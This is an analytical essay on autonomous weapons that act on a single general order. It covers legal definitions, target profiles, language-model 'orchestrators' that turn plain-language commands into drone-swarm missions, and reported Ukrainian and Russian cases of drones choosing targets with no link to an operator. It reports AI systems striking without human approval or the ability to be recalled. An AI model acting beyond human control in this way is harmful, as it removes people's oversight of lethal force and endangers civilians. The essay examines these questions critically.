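# Autonomous weapons that act on a single order, and the dispute over meaningful human control

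## How an attack is decided, and what counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon selects and strikes targets without further action by anyone once a person has activated it. Navies have had simple ones since about 1980, such as the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on warships that searches for incoming missiles, tracks them and fires on them with no input from its operator during the engagement (Sari 2026). Aurel Sari, who teaches international law at the University of Exeter, notes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that armed forces have so far used such weapons mostly where there are few civilians, and against plainly military targets such as missiles and aircraft. Sari expects artificial intelligence and better sensors to lead to their use in more varied surroundings and against more kinds of target.

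Suppose a commander sends a group of armed drones over a valley with the order to stop all military vehicles there until dawn. The order sets a goal, an area and a time limit, but does not name specific vehicles. The commander does not know how many vehicles will come, which road they will take, or who will be standing next to them. By morning the drones may have struck nine times without a person approving any of the strikes. An order like this, which leaves the choice of particular targets and tactics to the system, is a general tasking order.

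Did the commander control those strikes in a sense that should count legally or morally, or should a person have had to approve each one? Diplomats and campaigners usually treat this as a question about "meaningful human control", a phrase with no agreed meaning.

### The steps of an attack

An attack has roughly six steps: find, identify, select, authorise, strike and assess. In the valley, a sensor finds a warm shape moving along a road. A person or machine identifies it as an army truck rather than a farmer's, selects it over the other trucks in view, and authorises the strike. After the strike, a person or machine assesses whether the truck is out of action and whether anyone else was hurt.

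NATO's doctrine spreads these steps over a much longer procedure, which Sari describes in detail. For targets known in advance, analysts collect candidates and write up what each one is and why it matters to the enemy. Each candidate then goes through a validation review, which determines whether it is a lawful military objective and whether the rules of engagement (a force's own orders on when it may shoot) permit a strike. Staff rank the targets that pass and send the approved list to the units. The crew must still confirm, by eye or electronically, that the thing in front of them is the target on the list. The member governments decide in the North Atlantic Council which types of target may enter the procedure. When a target turns up unexpectedly, staff apply the same tests faster and in less detail.

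Selecting a target therefore means narrowing down candidates in many stages, and Sari argues that armed forces could in principle delegate any of these stages to a machine. They already delegate parts of the process. Project Maven, an American programme, uses computer vision to detect and classify objects in video and satellite images, and passes the results to human analysts. Lawyers call this a decision-support system, meaning that it produces advice and at least one person comes between that advice and the use of a weapon. According to Sari, no existing system automates the whole process, and a weapon in the field has neither the computing power nor the intelligence feeds to do so.

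An autonomous weapon takes over the last steps in deciding an attack. The commander in the valley has already chosen the category, military vehicles, and engineers or staff have turned it into a target profile, the set of sensor readings that the system treats as a target. The drones search the area and compare what they find with the profile. The system treats a match as authorisation to attack, so nobody approves the strike separately.

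A person's role in an attack is usually described with the metaphor of a loop. With a person in the loop, the drone finds and identifies the truck, then strikes only if the person approves. With a person on the loop, the drone strikes unless someone who is watching stops it. Militaries supervise defensive guns of the Phalanx type this way, according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross. With people out of the loop, nobody approves or vetoes a strike once the system is active. One example is the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition, which is a flying bomb that circles until it finds something to hit. It searches a set area for radar emissions, compares them with a library of hostile signatures and attacks any match. People still choose the area, the library and the moment of launch, so "out of the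 loop" describes only the strikes.

U.S. policy on autonomous weapons does not use the phrase "human in the loop." The think tank CSIS pointed this out about the version before the 2023 revision in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. The closest equivalents are the categories in the U.S. Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023): semi-autonomous, operator-supervised autonomous, and autonomous.

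A rule of per-strike approval, under which a person must authorise each strike on each target before it happens, is stricter than the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon. Such a weapon may engage only individual targets, or a "specific target group", that an operator has selected, and the Department gives a particular formation of enemy tanks as an example of a group. An operator could therefore select a column of twelve tanks once and let the weapon attack them one after another. The weapon would still be semi-autonomous under the directive, even though nobody would have approved each strike separately.

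### Three duties in the law of war

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of war, places three main duties on anyone who attacks.

Distinction means attackers may aim only at combatants or military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. The drones may hit an army truck full of shells but not a lorry taking flour to the village.

Even when the target is lawful, proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the military gain. If the army truck has stopped next to a crowded bus, destroying the truck may not justify the deaths on the bus.

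The rule of precaution requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and to take care to spare civilians. Often this just means checking the target again, or waiting until a targeted truck has left a village.

Distinction is easier for some objects than for others. The ICRC separates objects that are military by nature, such as warships and military radars, from objects that become military only through their purpose or use. A baker's van can be a lawful target while it carries mortar bombs, but a target profile based on shape and heat would not distinguish it from the same van carrying bread. The ICRC considers generalised profiles ill-suited to such objects.

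The duties also depend on one another. Sari points out that nobody can weigh civilian harm against the value of a target before verifying what the target is. All the duties require facts about a particular vehicle at a particular place and time, and the commander in the valley has none of those facts when giving the order. Lawyers disagree about whether a commander can fulfil the duties once, at activation, or whether the duties continue to apply until each strike.

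### Three definitions

The definition of autonomous weapons in a rule would determine whether it covered the drones in the valley. Noah Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what the term means. The three definitions that matter most here are the American one, the Red Cross's, and the one that governments have negotiated in Geneva.

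The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that states use to ban or restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers and incendiary weapons. Olivia Le Poidevin reported for Reuters in March 2026 that 128 states were taking part. They decide by consensus, so one government can hold up all the others, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) lists this among the most prominent criticisms of the process. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts drafted elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons, and adopted its report on 4 September 2026.

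The U.S. Department of Defense counts as autonomous any weapon system that, after activation, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The ICRC uses nearly the same words and adds that sensor readings that fit a generalised target profile trigger the strike, so the user does not know in advance exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Sari's post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, quotes paragraph 25 of the Geneva report, which describes a combination of weapons and other technology that together can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life as the result, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

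| Does the definition cover... | United States | Red Cross | Geneva, paragraph 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the drones in the valley? | Yes | Yes | Yes, on a natural reading |
| a weapon that a watching operator can stop? | Yes, expressly | Yes | Yes, if it can work without the operator |
| a mine? | No, the directive does not apply to mines | Yes | Probably not |
| a missile sent at one target that a person chose? | No | No | No, under the June 2026 draft |
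| a weapon whose force cannot kill? | Yes | Yes, nothing in the wording excludes it | No |
| software that only advises a person? | No | No | Not by itself |

Definitions differ on whether mines count as autonomous weapons. The ICRC includes them because the user does not choose the particular victim, which is also true of a hunting drone. Sari excludes them because a mine merely reacts to whatever touches or approaches it and does not choose between candidates. The U.S. Department of Defense excludes mines from its directive, along with unguided munitions and cyber capabilities. The experts in Geneva have treated mines as a matter for an existing CCW protocol. The ICRC's wider definition also fits its argument for new law on autonomous weapons, for which it cites the landmine treaties as a precedent.

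All three definitions leave out a weapon that homes in on a target that a person has already picked, but it can be hard to distinguish a picked target from a category of targets. The United States explicitly counts a particular flight of enemy aircraft as a specific target group, but not a general class of targets or even a single model of tank. "All military vehicles in the valley until dawn" is a general class, so the drones are autonomous weapons under the directive. The June 2026 draft of the Geneva text excluded systems where the people in charge of the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets". Without a clarification like the American one, that phrase by itself does not rule out the strained argument that the vehicles in the valley are a group and that the commander determined it.

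Delegates in Geneva spent much of their time on whether the definition of an autonomous weapon should include the word "identify". The draft of November 2024 covered systems that could "identify and/or select, and engage" a target. By September 2025 the Chair's text had only "select and engage". *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, from Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks, describes a controversy over whether to restore "identify". The word returned in paragraph 25 of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' working draft of 18 December. The wording matters because a definition covers fewer weapons if it requires them to perform more functions alone.

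Sari doubts that any list of verbs can define an autonomous weapon, because the operator and the machine share the work each verb describes. For the fourth truck of the night, for example, the commander chose the category of target and the drone found the particular truck. Sari would base the definition on how they divide the work, which seems right, since disputes about control are also about that division.

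The word "lethal" also narrows the Geneva text. A drone that disabled a vehicle's electronics but could not hurt the crew would fall under the American directive, which covers non-lethal and non-kinetic force, but not under paragraph 25. This makes little difference for the valley as long as the drones carry explosives.

Sari's main objection to paragraph 25 concerns the words "a combination ... operating together". Earlier drafts used the term "functionally integrated", which limited the definition to components the weapon needs to work. Sari gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station was not part of the weapon under the old wording, but its status under the new wording is less clear. The Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told delegates on 31 August that the new phrase means the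 same and only avoids terms that delegations understood differently. Sari replies in EJIL: Talk! that engineers design functional integration into a weapon, whereas components can "operate together" in a much looser arrangement that changes from one strike to the next.

Modern forces increasingly divide an attack among connected components. For example, one sensor detects a vehicle, a computer elsewhere classifies it, a third node checks the result and the closest launcher fires. Which node does which job may change with the circumstances, so it may not be possible to say in advance what "the weapon system" consists of. The word "capable" broadens the definition further because, read literally, it includes any component that could contribute to a strike, even if it never does. It might even cover decision-support software that feeds data to an autonomous weapon, although SIPRI judged that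 an earlier draft would not have included such software.

Sari does not call the breadth a flaw, and states may in practice follow the Chair's narrower understanding. But that understanding rests on a remark at a meeting, while the report itself uses the looser wording. This could cause a practical problem. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, obliges its parties to review the legality of new weapons, and Sari suggests that this duty might now extend to sensors and computers that are not weapons at all. If the drones over the valley rely on a surveillance aircraft at midnight and a border radar at three, the reviewing lawyer has no fixed list of parts to examine.

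## What a single order leaves for the machine to decide

The American directive classes the Harpy, the Phalanx and the drones over the valley as autonomous weapons. That class is too broad for a discussion of control, because the crew that switches on a Phalanx knows roughly what it will shoot at and where, while the commander in the valley knows little more than the category of target and the deadline. Comparing a general tasking order with four other arrangements helps show which decisions it leaves to the machine.

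### Four arrangements that resemble it

*Target profiles*, a 2019 discussion paper by the British campaign group Article 36, distinguishes weapons that apply force to a "where and when" from weapons that apply force to a "what". An artillery crew chooses the place and time of a strike. A weapon of the second kind carries a description of its target and strikes wherever and whenever its sensors find something that matches. Article 36 includes some guided missiles in this group because they home in on a sensor match. But if a person has already located a particular warship, decided to sink it and aimed the missile at it, the missile only has to get there, and the description is unlikely to lead it to the wrong target.

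Some older weapons leave a bit more to the machine. The CBU-105, an American bomb used in Iraq in 2003, releases 40 submunitions over a group of armoured vehicles, and each one picks its own vehicle. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, explains in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), written for the Washington think tank CNAS, that the Pentagon treats the bomb as semi-autonomous because a person chose the group. The pilot knows which vehicles are in the group but not which submunition will hit which vehicle.

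Whoever launches a Harpy may not know whether there is a radar in the search area. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, points out that the last human decision is to launch the weapon, and that it involves no judgement about a particular target. The manufacturer's promotional material describes a weapon that loiters for many hours and attacks radars autonomously, but in 2015 the company told Saxon that a person is always in the loop and that current systems have no loitering mode. Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, a 2023 submission to a British parliamentary inquiry, says that outsiders generally cannot use public sources to verify the operator's part in authorising a strike.

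Even if the promotional material is accurate, an order to launch a Harpy leaves the machine less to decide than the order in the valley does. The Harpy attacks only radars, and each launch produces at most one strike.

Much like the drones, the Phalanx can fire repeatedly on one activation. According to Watts, the model on British ships can reportedly track six targets at once. But it is mounted on a ship and engages threats that come to it. Article 36's *Considerations on the development of an international legal instrument on autonomous weapons* (2024) accepts that people can keep meaningful control over anti-missile systems, because users can understand what will trigger them and decide where and for how long they run. Article 36 wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, so repeated firing by itself is evidently not its main objection. Watts is less comfortable with the precedent because,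 as operators of air defences have moved from active control to supervision, some appear to have lost track of what was happening and how the system made its targeting decisions.

A swarm that needs a person's approval for every strike is the arrangement that looks most like a general tasking order. The drones might divide up the valley, search it and follow vehicles without help, but they would hold fire until someone approved each attack. The Switchblade 300, a small American loitering munition, works this way one weapon at a time. Its manufacturer says that operators must approve strikes and can call off an attack if, for example, a civilian walks into the area.

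Article 36 notes that the same armed drone can be part of an autonomous weapon system in one configuration and not in another, depending on whether a separate computer or a person directs its force at a target. Someone inspecting the drone on the ground could not tell whether it was part of such a system.

CNAS considers human approval of each target impractical for some weapons. The CBU-105's submunitions strike within seconds of their release, so 40 of them would need 40 operators. This argument is good for submunitions but weaker for drones that can circle for hours while an operator reviews an image.

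### What an order can fix

An order can specify the types of target, the area, the duration, the number of engagements, the tactics, and how far the machine may revise the plan, or it can leave any of these to the machine. The five cases compare roughly as follows.

| | Missile at a chosen target | Harpy | Phalanx | Swarm with per-strike approval | Order in the valley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target types | One object that a person picked | Radars that match a library | Incoming missiles and aircraft | Whatever a person approves | Any military vehicle |
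| Area | Around the target | A set search area | The air around the ship | A set search area | The valley |
| Duration | The flight | Hours | As long as the crew leaves it on | Hours | Until dawn |
| Engagements | One | One per weapon | Many | One per approval | As many as the drones can carry out |
| Tactics left to the machine | The final approach | The search, and which match to attack | Which threat to shoot first, and when | Searching and tracking | Searching, tracking, timing, and which drone attacks what |
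| Revising the plan | No | No | Only the order of fire | Yes, but not the decision to strike | Yes, to a degree that the order may not state |

The valley order is loose on nearly every row. Each of the other cases is tight on at least one important row: the missile on its target, the Harpy on types and number, the Phalanx on place, and the supervised swarm on the strike itself. Whether an order counts as a general tasking order is therefore a matter of degree. "Stop up to three tracked vehicles on the north road before midnight" still counts as one, though it leaves the drones far less to decide than the valley order does.

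The area and duration of an attack determine how much the commander can know. A CBU-105 at its usual height covers about 1,500 by 500 feet, and the attack is over almost immediately. In the 1990s the Pentagon developed LOCAAS, a small flying weapon for hunting missile launchers. It could search 62 square miles (about 160 square kilometres) for anything that matched its target library. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it. According to CNAS, leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially as the search area or the mission grew. A data link to an operator would have helped, but it added cost and gave the enemy something to attack.

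Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph from the US Army War College, argues that the hunting weapons of the 1980s and 1990s were also too expensive to launch at targets that might not be there, and that cheap drones and better AI have made such launches worthwhile. Deveraux imagines a headquarters that watches a few areas with its own sensors and sends autonomous weapons into others to hunt for rocket launchers or tents with heavy radio emissions. A commander who can afford to lose the weapons has less reason to find out what is in an area before sending them there.

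The more targets a weapon engages, the more mistakes it can be expected to make. Article 36 makes this point and admits that any fixed cap on engagements would probably be arbitrary. If nothing else limits the number of strikes, the number of warheads does. Thirty drones with one charge each can make at most thirty strikes, whether or not they hit the right targets.

An order that leaves tactics open lets the machine influence the risk to civilians. Many tactical choices, such as whether a drone approaches from the east, raise little concern. But the timing of a strike also determines who is nearby. The same truck may be alone on a bridge at 2:10 and beside a row of houses at 2:14, and a system that waits for the easiest shot may wait until 2:14.

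"Revising the plan" covers two different powers. If a drone crashes, the rest can divide up its part of the valley, and the commander would presumably want them to. If the drones run out of trucks and move on to a fuel depot, they have changed the order itself. Deveraux reads American policy as forbidding this. On this reading, a system that cannot do its job within its limits may not continue under a broader idea of what the commander wanted. It must get new guidance from an operator, and if it cannot, it must return to base or destroy itself. The directive's wording is less exact, requiring engagements to stay within limits "consistent with commander and operator intentions".

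### From a goal to a strike

After the commander gives the order and before the first strike, the system has to divide the goal into tasks, assign them to particular drones, and decide which objects are targets. After a strike, it assesses the results and reassigns the drones. DefenseScoop (2026) reported in the spring that the Pentagon wanted "end-to-end autonomous completion" of such missions in a swarm trial planned for that summer.

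A weapon that acts on a single order can be built with layers of AI models. According to TechSpot, in a demonstration by the American company Scout AI, a model with more than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) took a typed command and planned the mission. It then passed tasks to models about a tenth of that size on a ground vehicle and several drones. Each smaller model acted as a separate agent and issued commands to the software that drove or flew its machine.

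The commander sees the start of this sequence and, later, the wreckage, and what happens in between depends on earlier events. Suppose one drone reports a truck behind a barn and a closer drone goes to attack it. The second drone is there because of where the previous strike took place, and it may be relying on the first drone's identification. If the first drone mistook a tractor for a truck, the second can repeat the mistake. CNAS expects weapons to share target information and coordinate their strikes after launch. It sees this mainly as an advantage because such a group can hit as much with fewer munitions.

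The most important step for human control is turning "military vehicles" into a target profile. Article 36 uses landmines as the simplest illustration. An anti-personnel mine is meant for soldiers, but its profile may be "anything that presses down with more than 10 kilograms", which includes children and goats. An anti-vehicle mine might require 150 kilograms. A profile only approximates the intended target, and the weapon acts on the profile. One based on engine heat would match army trucks very well, but it would also match other vehicles on the road.

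Article 36 concludes that commanders must know everything that falls within the profile, including the things they don't want to hit. They don't need to know the sensor values, but someone must have tested the weapon on other objects as well as tanks. Machine learning makes this harder. A system trained on images may identify army trucks by features that nobody can name, and the objects it mistakes for army trucks may not look like them to a person.

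Exceptions have the same difficulty. If a commander adds "and spare ambulances", the system needs a second profile, for ambulances, and some rule for what counts as close to one. Many kinds of vehicle serve as ambulances, and a muddy red cross at night may not match any profile. Article 36 is also concerned that a list of protected profiles puts the burden on civilians to be recognisable, whereas the law presumes that things are civilian unless there is evidence to the contrary. Article 36 suggests that operators should not count on such exceptions when they estimate civilian harm, which seems sensible even if one thinks the exceptions are worth having.

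In older weapons, engineers wrote the target profile long before the battle, and a lawyer could review it. If software interprets the commander's words during the mission, it may have to decide whether "military vehicles" includes a civilian lorry that carries soldiers, and whether "stop" means destroy or merely block the road. The system is then writing part of its own target profile. Article 36 suggests a ban on profiles that a system creates or changes while in use, because no commander could have judged them beforehand. An orchestrator that only chooses from a fixed menu of tested profiles would avoid this problem but be somewhat less flexible.

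### "Higher-level intent"

British military doctrine once reserved the word "autonomous" for machines that could do this kind of interpretation. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017) defined an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Such a system could use that understanding and its perception of its surroundings to choose a course of action that would bring about a desired state, with or without human oversight. An automated system followed set rules in response to its sensors, so anyone who knew the rules could predict its output. The Ministry added that fully autonomous weapons did not exist and were unlikely to for many years, if ever.

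Critics saw this definition as a way to avoid the problem. Article 36's *Shifting definitions* (2018) objected that autonomous weapons, so defined, were technologically infeasible, and welcomed signs that the Ministry was becoming more flexible. Watts repeats the complaint that the definition set a very high and possibly unattainable standard, and adds that it differed from those of many other states, which made it hard for Britain to lead the international debate. Under that definition, a Harpy would have counted as merely automated. The Ministry has since withdrawn the doctrine. By 2022, Britain's defence laboratory defined autonomy as a system's use of AI to determine its own course of action, according to POST's *Automation in Military Operations* (2022), a briefing for Parliament.

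The old definition reads differently now that language models can turn ordinary orders into plans. In January 2026 the Pentagon offered up to $100 million in prizes for an "orchestrator", software that converts a commander's intent into machine execution. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) quotes Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who wanted people to command through plain language that expresses "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities". His wording is close to a description of higher-level intent. In February Scout AI (2026) said its own product already translated a high-level objective into coordinated actions by air and ground vehicles. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reported that the Pentagon's programme had moved forward by 19 November.

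How much this weakens the objection depends on what "understanding" requires. If a system only has to take an order in words, choose among possible plans and adjust as things change, then language models have largely answered the objection, and the category is no longer empty. The demonstrations are much weaker evidence if the system must grasp why the commander wants the vehicles stopped, and when destroying one more truck would defeat that purpose. Scout AI's target was a single unarmed test truck, which the system could find and destroy without working out anything the order left unsaid.

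Either way, the complaint about Britain's isolation still holds. A more basic problem is that a machine's ability to understand is a poor test of how much control a person has kept. The Harpy understands nothing, yet people make their last decision when they launch it, while a system that understood intent could still need human approval before every strike.

Plain-language control may even leave the person giving the order with less understanding of the target profile. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wants any service member to be able to give such orders, without a specially trained pilot for each drone. Someone who can command a swarm after an hour's practice may not have learned which objects the system misidentifies as tanks. Donovan said that the human must always understand what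 the system is doing and why, but making orders easier to give does not ensure this.

### Orders to subordinates

Commanders have always given general orders to people. A captain tells a lieutenant to stop all military vehicles in the valley until dawn, then goes to bed without approving any individual shot. If that is acceptable, why should it matter that drones carry out the same order?

To carry out the order, the lieutenant relies on a lot of knowledge that isn't in it. The lieutenant knows that the brigade needs the bridge tomorrow, that there is a market in the village on Thursdays, and that the captain would not want a burning fuel tanker next to the school. If the order is unclear, the lieutenant can ask what "stop" means. If a column turns up under a white flag, the lieutenant knows not to attack it without being told. Developers could give a language model some of this context,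 such as maps, earlier orders and a list of market days. But it is difficult to list everything that two officers take for granted, and people tend to discover the omissions when something goes wrong.

The lieutenant can also refuse an order, and has a legal duty to refuse a plainly criminal one. Engineers can build software that declines certain instructions, but other people decide in advance what it will decline, and no court can try the software for obeying. CNAS, which broadly favours these weapons, insists that only people can make the legal determinations and answer for them. So delegating to drones, unlike delegating to a lieutenant, does not add a second responsible person to the captain's decision.

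The lieutenant's judgement is fallible too. Saxon observes that armies train soldiers to shoot and move by instinct, because hesitation gets people killed. CNAS cites an analysis of US operations in Afghanistan, which found that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties US forces inflicted, and that people made most of those mistakes. A drone with a good profile might make fewer of them. But thirty drones with the same profile may well all make the same mistake about the same kind of van, which thirty soldiers would not do.

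Good officers expect a subordinate to depart from the wording of an order when circumstances change, as long as the commander's purpose is clear. On Deveraux's reading, American policy does not let machines do this and requires them to return when the order no longer fits the situation. That is prudent, given how little of the commander's context a machine shares. But the comparison with a trusted subordinate then cannot justify giving a machine a general tasking order, because that trust depends on judgement the policy does not allow the machine to use.

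### Thirty drones and two fields

An invented example shows how much the outcome depends on facts outside both the order and the weapon. Thirty drones must stop military vehicles in a field of 20 square kilometres for six hours. They strike 90% of the military vehicles that enter and wrongly strike 5% of the civilian ones. The example has two versions. Forty vehicles enter in each, but the mix of military and civilian vehicles differs.

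| | First field | Second field |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 30 | 4 |
| Civilian vehicles | 10 | 36 |
| Correct strikes to expect | 27 | 3.6 |
| Wrong strikes to expect | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Share of strikes that are wrong | 2% | 33% |

Averaged over many such nights, the drones in the first field hit 0.9 × 30 = 27 military vehicles and 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 civilian ones, so about 2% of strikes are wrong. In the second field they hit 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 military vehicles and 0.05 × 36 = 1.8 civilian ones, so a third of strikes are wrong. The order and the drones are the same in both fields, so the difference comes entirely from the traffic.

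With M military and C civilian vehicles, the share of wrong strikes is

0.05C ÷ (0.05C + 0.9M).

Half of all strikes are wrong when civilian vehicles outnumber military ones by 18 to 1. If no military vehicle comes, every strike is wrong, and forty civilian vehicles would lead to two wrong strikes on average. Article 36 makes the same point without numbers, saying that for a weapon that strikes once, the chance of hitting a military vehicle may depend directly on how many civilian vehicles are around.

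To reduce the share of wrong strikes in the second field to the first field's 2%, the drones would need to be accurate enough to wrongly strike only about one civilian vehicle in 540, instead of one in 20. If the drones were cruder, with a warm engine as the whole profile, and struck 90% of all vehicles, a quarter of the strikes in the first field would be wrong and nine in ten in the second.

This also undermines the old British idea that anyone who knows an automated system's rules can predict its output. A commander could know the drones' rules perfectly and still not know whether to expect one wrong strike in fifty or one in three.

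The 5% also depends on which vehicles the drones encounter. Suppose that nearly all the wrong strikes in testing were on one model of farm truck that looks like an army truck from above, and that this model made up about a twentieth of the civilian vehicles in the test. In a valley where most farmers drive that model, the drones would hit most of the civilian traffic, even though the 5% was correct for the place where they were tested.

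The mix can also change during the six hours. An army column might pass in the first hour, and farmers might set out for market in the last. The commander who gave the order at midnight, with good information about the first field, would then have drones operating in the second under the same order.

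## Systems tested or used this way

Armed forces seldom publish the orders they give their weapons, so outsiders rely mostly on manufacturers' statements and wreckage. In four cases, someone has claimed that a drone in the field picked its own target: a Ukrainian test near Bakhmut, a Russian strike on the city of Zaporizhzhia, a Swedish demonstration, and a battle in Libya. Two companies, Scout AI and Auterion, have instead demonstrated software that works out how to attack a target.

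### Ten drones near Bakhmut

Matthew Sparkes made the Ukrainian test public in *New Scientist* on 10 June 2026, about two years after it took place. His source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center. According to SOFX's *Ukraine’s AI-Powered ‘Terminator’ Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* (2026), ten quadcopters flew several kilometres to a designated area, where they switched to what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode".

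The order specified the area but little else. It named no type of target because, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), the drones were to destroy anything they found there. The drones chose what to attack and when. They had no link to an operator and sent back no video, so nobody could watch or stop them. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) repeats Kokhanovskyy's remark, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead."

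Ukrainian crews later sent piloted drones over the area and concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Later accounts are more definite. *Line Crossed?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports two soldiers killed, and *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports "at least two". The original phrase doesn't support either number very well. The piloted drones also saw only the aftermath, and because artillery and ordinary drones kill people on that front line every day, a body found there does not show which weapon was responsible.

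The many articles about the test all rely on one witness, Kokhanovskyy, who sells drones and was speaking at a press event that the Ukrainian embassy hosted. Ukraine bans fully autonomous targeting of people in the final stage of an attack, but officials at the event said the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies. Kokhanovskyy therefore had some reason to present the technology as proven. But he also had reason not to advertise it by admitting to a test that Ukraine's rules seem to forbid. Gerald Mako's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) says Kyiv has not confirmed the story and probably won't.

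The date of the test is also uncertain. Mako puts it around mid-2024, while SOFX places it during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. Ukraine's big counteroffensive, which included the fighting around Bakhmut, was in the summer of 2023. By mid-2024 the Russians were attacking in that area, so one of the two details is probably wrong.

Accounts of "Terminator mode" also differ. In Komersant Ukrainian's *Ukrainian AI-powered drones are already selecting their own targets*, Roman Svitan, a Ukrainian military expert and flight instructor, describes it as software that takes over when a drone loses contact with its operator. By then the drone has too little battery left to return, so it looks for something to attack. If Svitan is right, the test was unusual because the crew planned from the start to use a mode that normally serves as a fallback. A fallback mode also complicates human control, because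 the commander who sends out a piloted drone may not know whether a person or the software will choose the target, since that depends on enemy jamming.

If everything happened as Kokhanovskyy described, the test would show that an army can assign an area to a group of drones and leave them to kill people in it. It would show much less about whether drones can follow the order in the valley, which requires them to tell military vehicles from other traffic. A drone that attacks everything it sees doesn't need to make that distinction, so civilians are protected only if someone has picked an area with no civilians in it.

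Using these weapons only in areas without civilians does not protect soldiers who are trying to surrender, and the law of war forbids attacking them. The Public's *The war in Ukraine has become a testing ground for combat robots* describes three wounded Russians who came out of a building in late January to surrender to an armed Ukrainian ground robot. Based on Kokhanovskyy's description, the Bakhmut drones would have attacked them.

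Kokhanovskyy's company apparently ran the test only once. One academic told New Scientist that the test must therefore have shown that drones fight better with a person in the loop. A couple of soldiers and one truck is a modest result for ten drones, which is consistent with that inference. But the legal ban could equally explain why nobody repeated the test.

### A petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

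On 6 July 2026 a Molniya, a small winged Russian drone, exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The New York Times reported on 24 August that an experimental AI system had been guiding the drone. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reported experts' view that these were the first people Russia had killed without a human in the loop.

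According to the Ukrainian account, people chose the petrol station and left the drone to choose what to hit there. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the New York Times investigation, describes the sequence. An operator programs the drone to fly to a particular place, and stored images of the terrain help it stay on course. As it gets close, it looks for a kind of object that its developers have trained it to recognise, such as a propane tank, and attacks it.

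The drone did not reach a tank. The investigative outlet The Insider reports that it failed to get around a building near the station and exploded there, and Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), which carries a Norwegian agency report, says it crashed into a wall. So the three people died because the drone flew badly, not because its software selected them or mistook them for something else. A drone with no ability to choose targets could have hit the same wall.

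The investigators found that the drones, a group of about six, had cameras but no antennas and were not transmitting. This is good evidence that nobody could steer them or call them off, but it is weak evidence about who chose the target, because a drone that flies to fixed coordinates doesn't need an antenna either.

The wreckage of other Molniyas contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots and machine vision that costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia confirmed the identification from photographs and said it does not sell the part in Russia. But such a computer could just help with navigation, and Ukrainian intelligence found the same module in a Russian cruise missile in August.

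Stronger evidence comes from the computer module in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian officials said that it was not encrypted, and that its code showed which kinds of target the system had learned to recognise and attack. The public has only the word of experts on one side of the war for this. The newspaper's reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones and photographed the modules, but the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians. Tu.no's headline accordingly attributes the finding to Ukraine, whereas *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, states as fact that the debris showed the drone choosing its own target.

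Mako worries that weapons without a data link will leave investigators little evidence, since there may be no operator logs or video. Zaporizhzhia is a partial exception, because some of the drones failed to explode and their developers had not encrypted the onboard computer. Investigators could therefore learn what the drone was able to attack, but not necessarily what was in its view in its last few seconds.

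Castellanos-Jankiewicz, who wants a treaty that would settle who is responsible for such deaths, writes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". This omits their most important choice, a particular petrol station in a city. The drone was searching for targets if it would have attacked a propane tank several streets away, but the published accounts suggest that it would only have attacked tanks at the station and was therefore choosing where to aim. Under the American directive, one could even argue that the tanks at a named station are a specific target group, which would make the drone semi-autonomous, like the bomb whose submunitions each pick a vehicle from a column.

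On either reading, people made the decision that endangered civilians. A more accurate drone following the same instructions would have blown up a propane tank at a petrol station.

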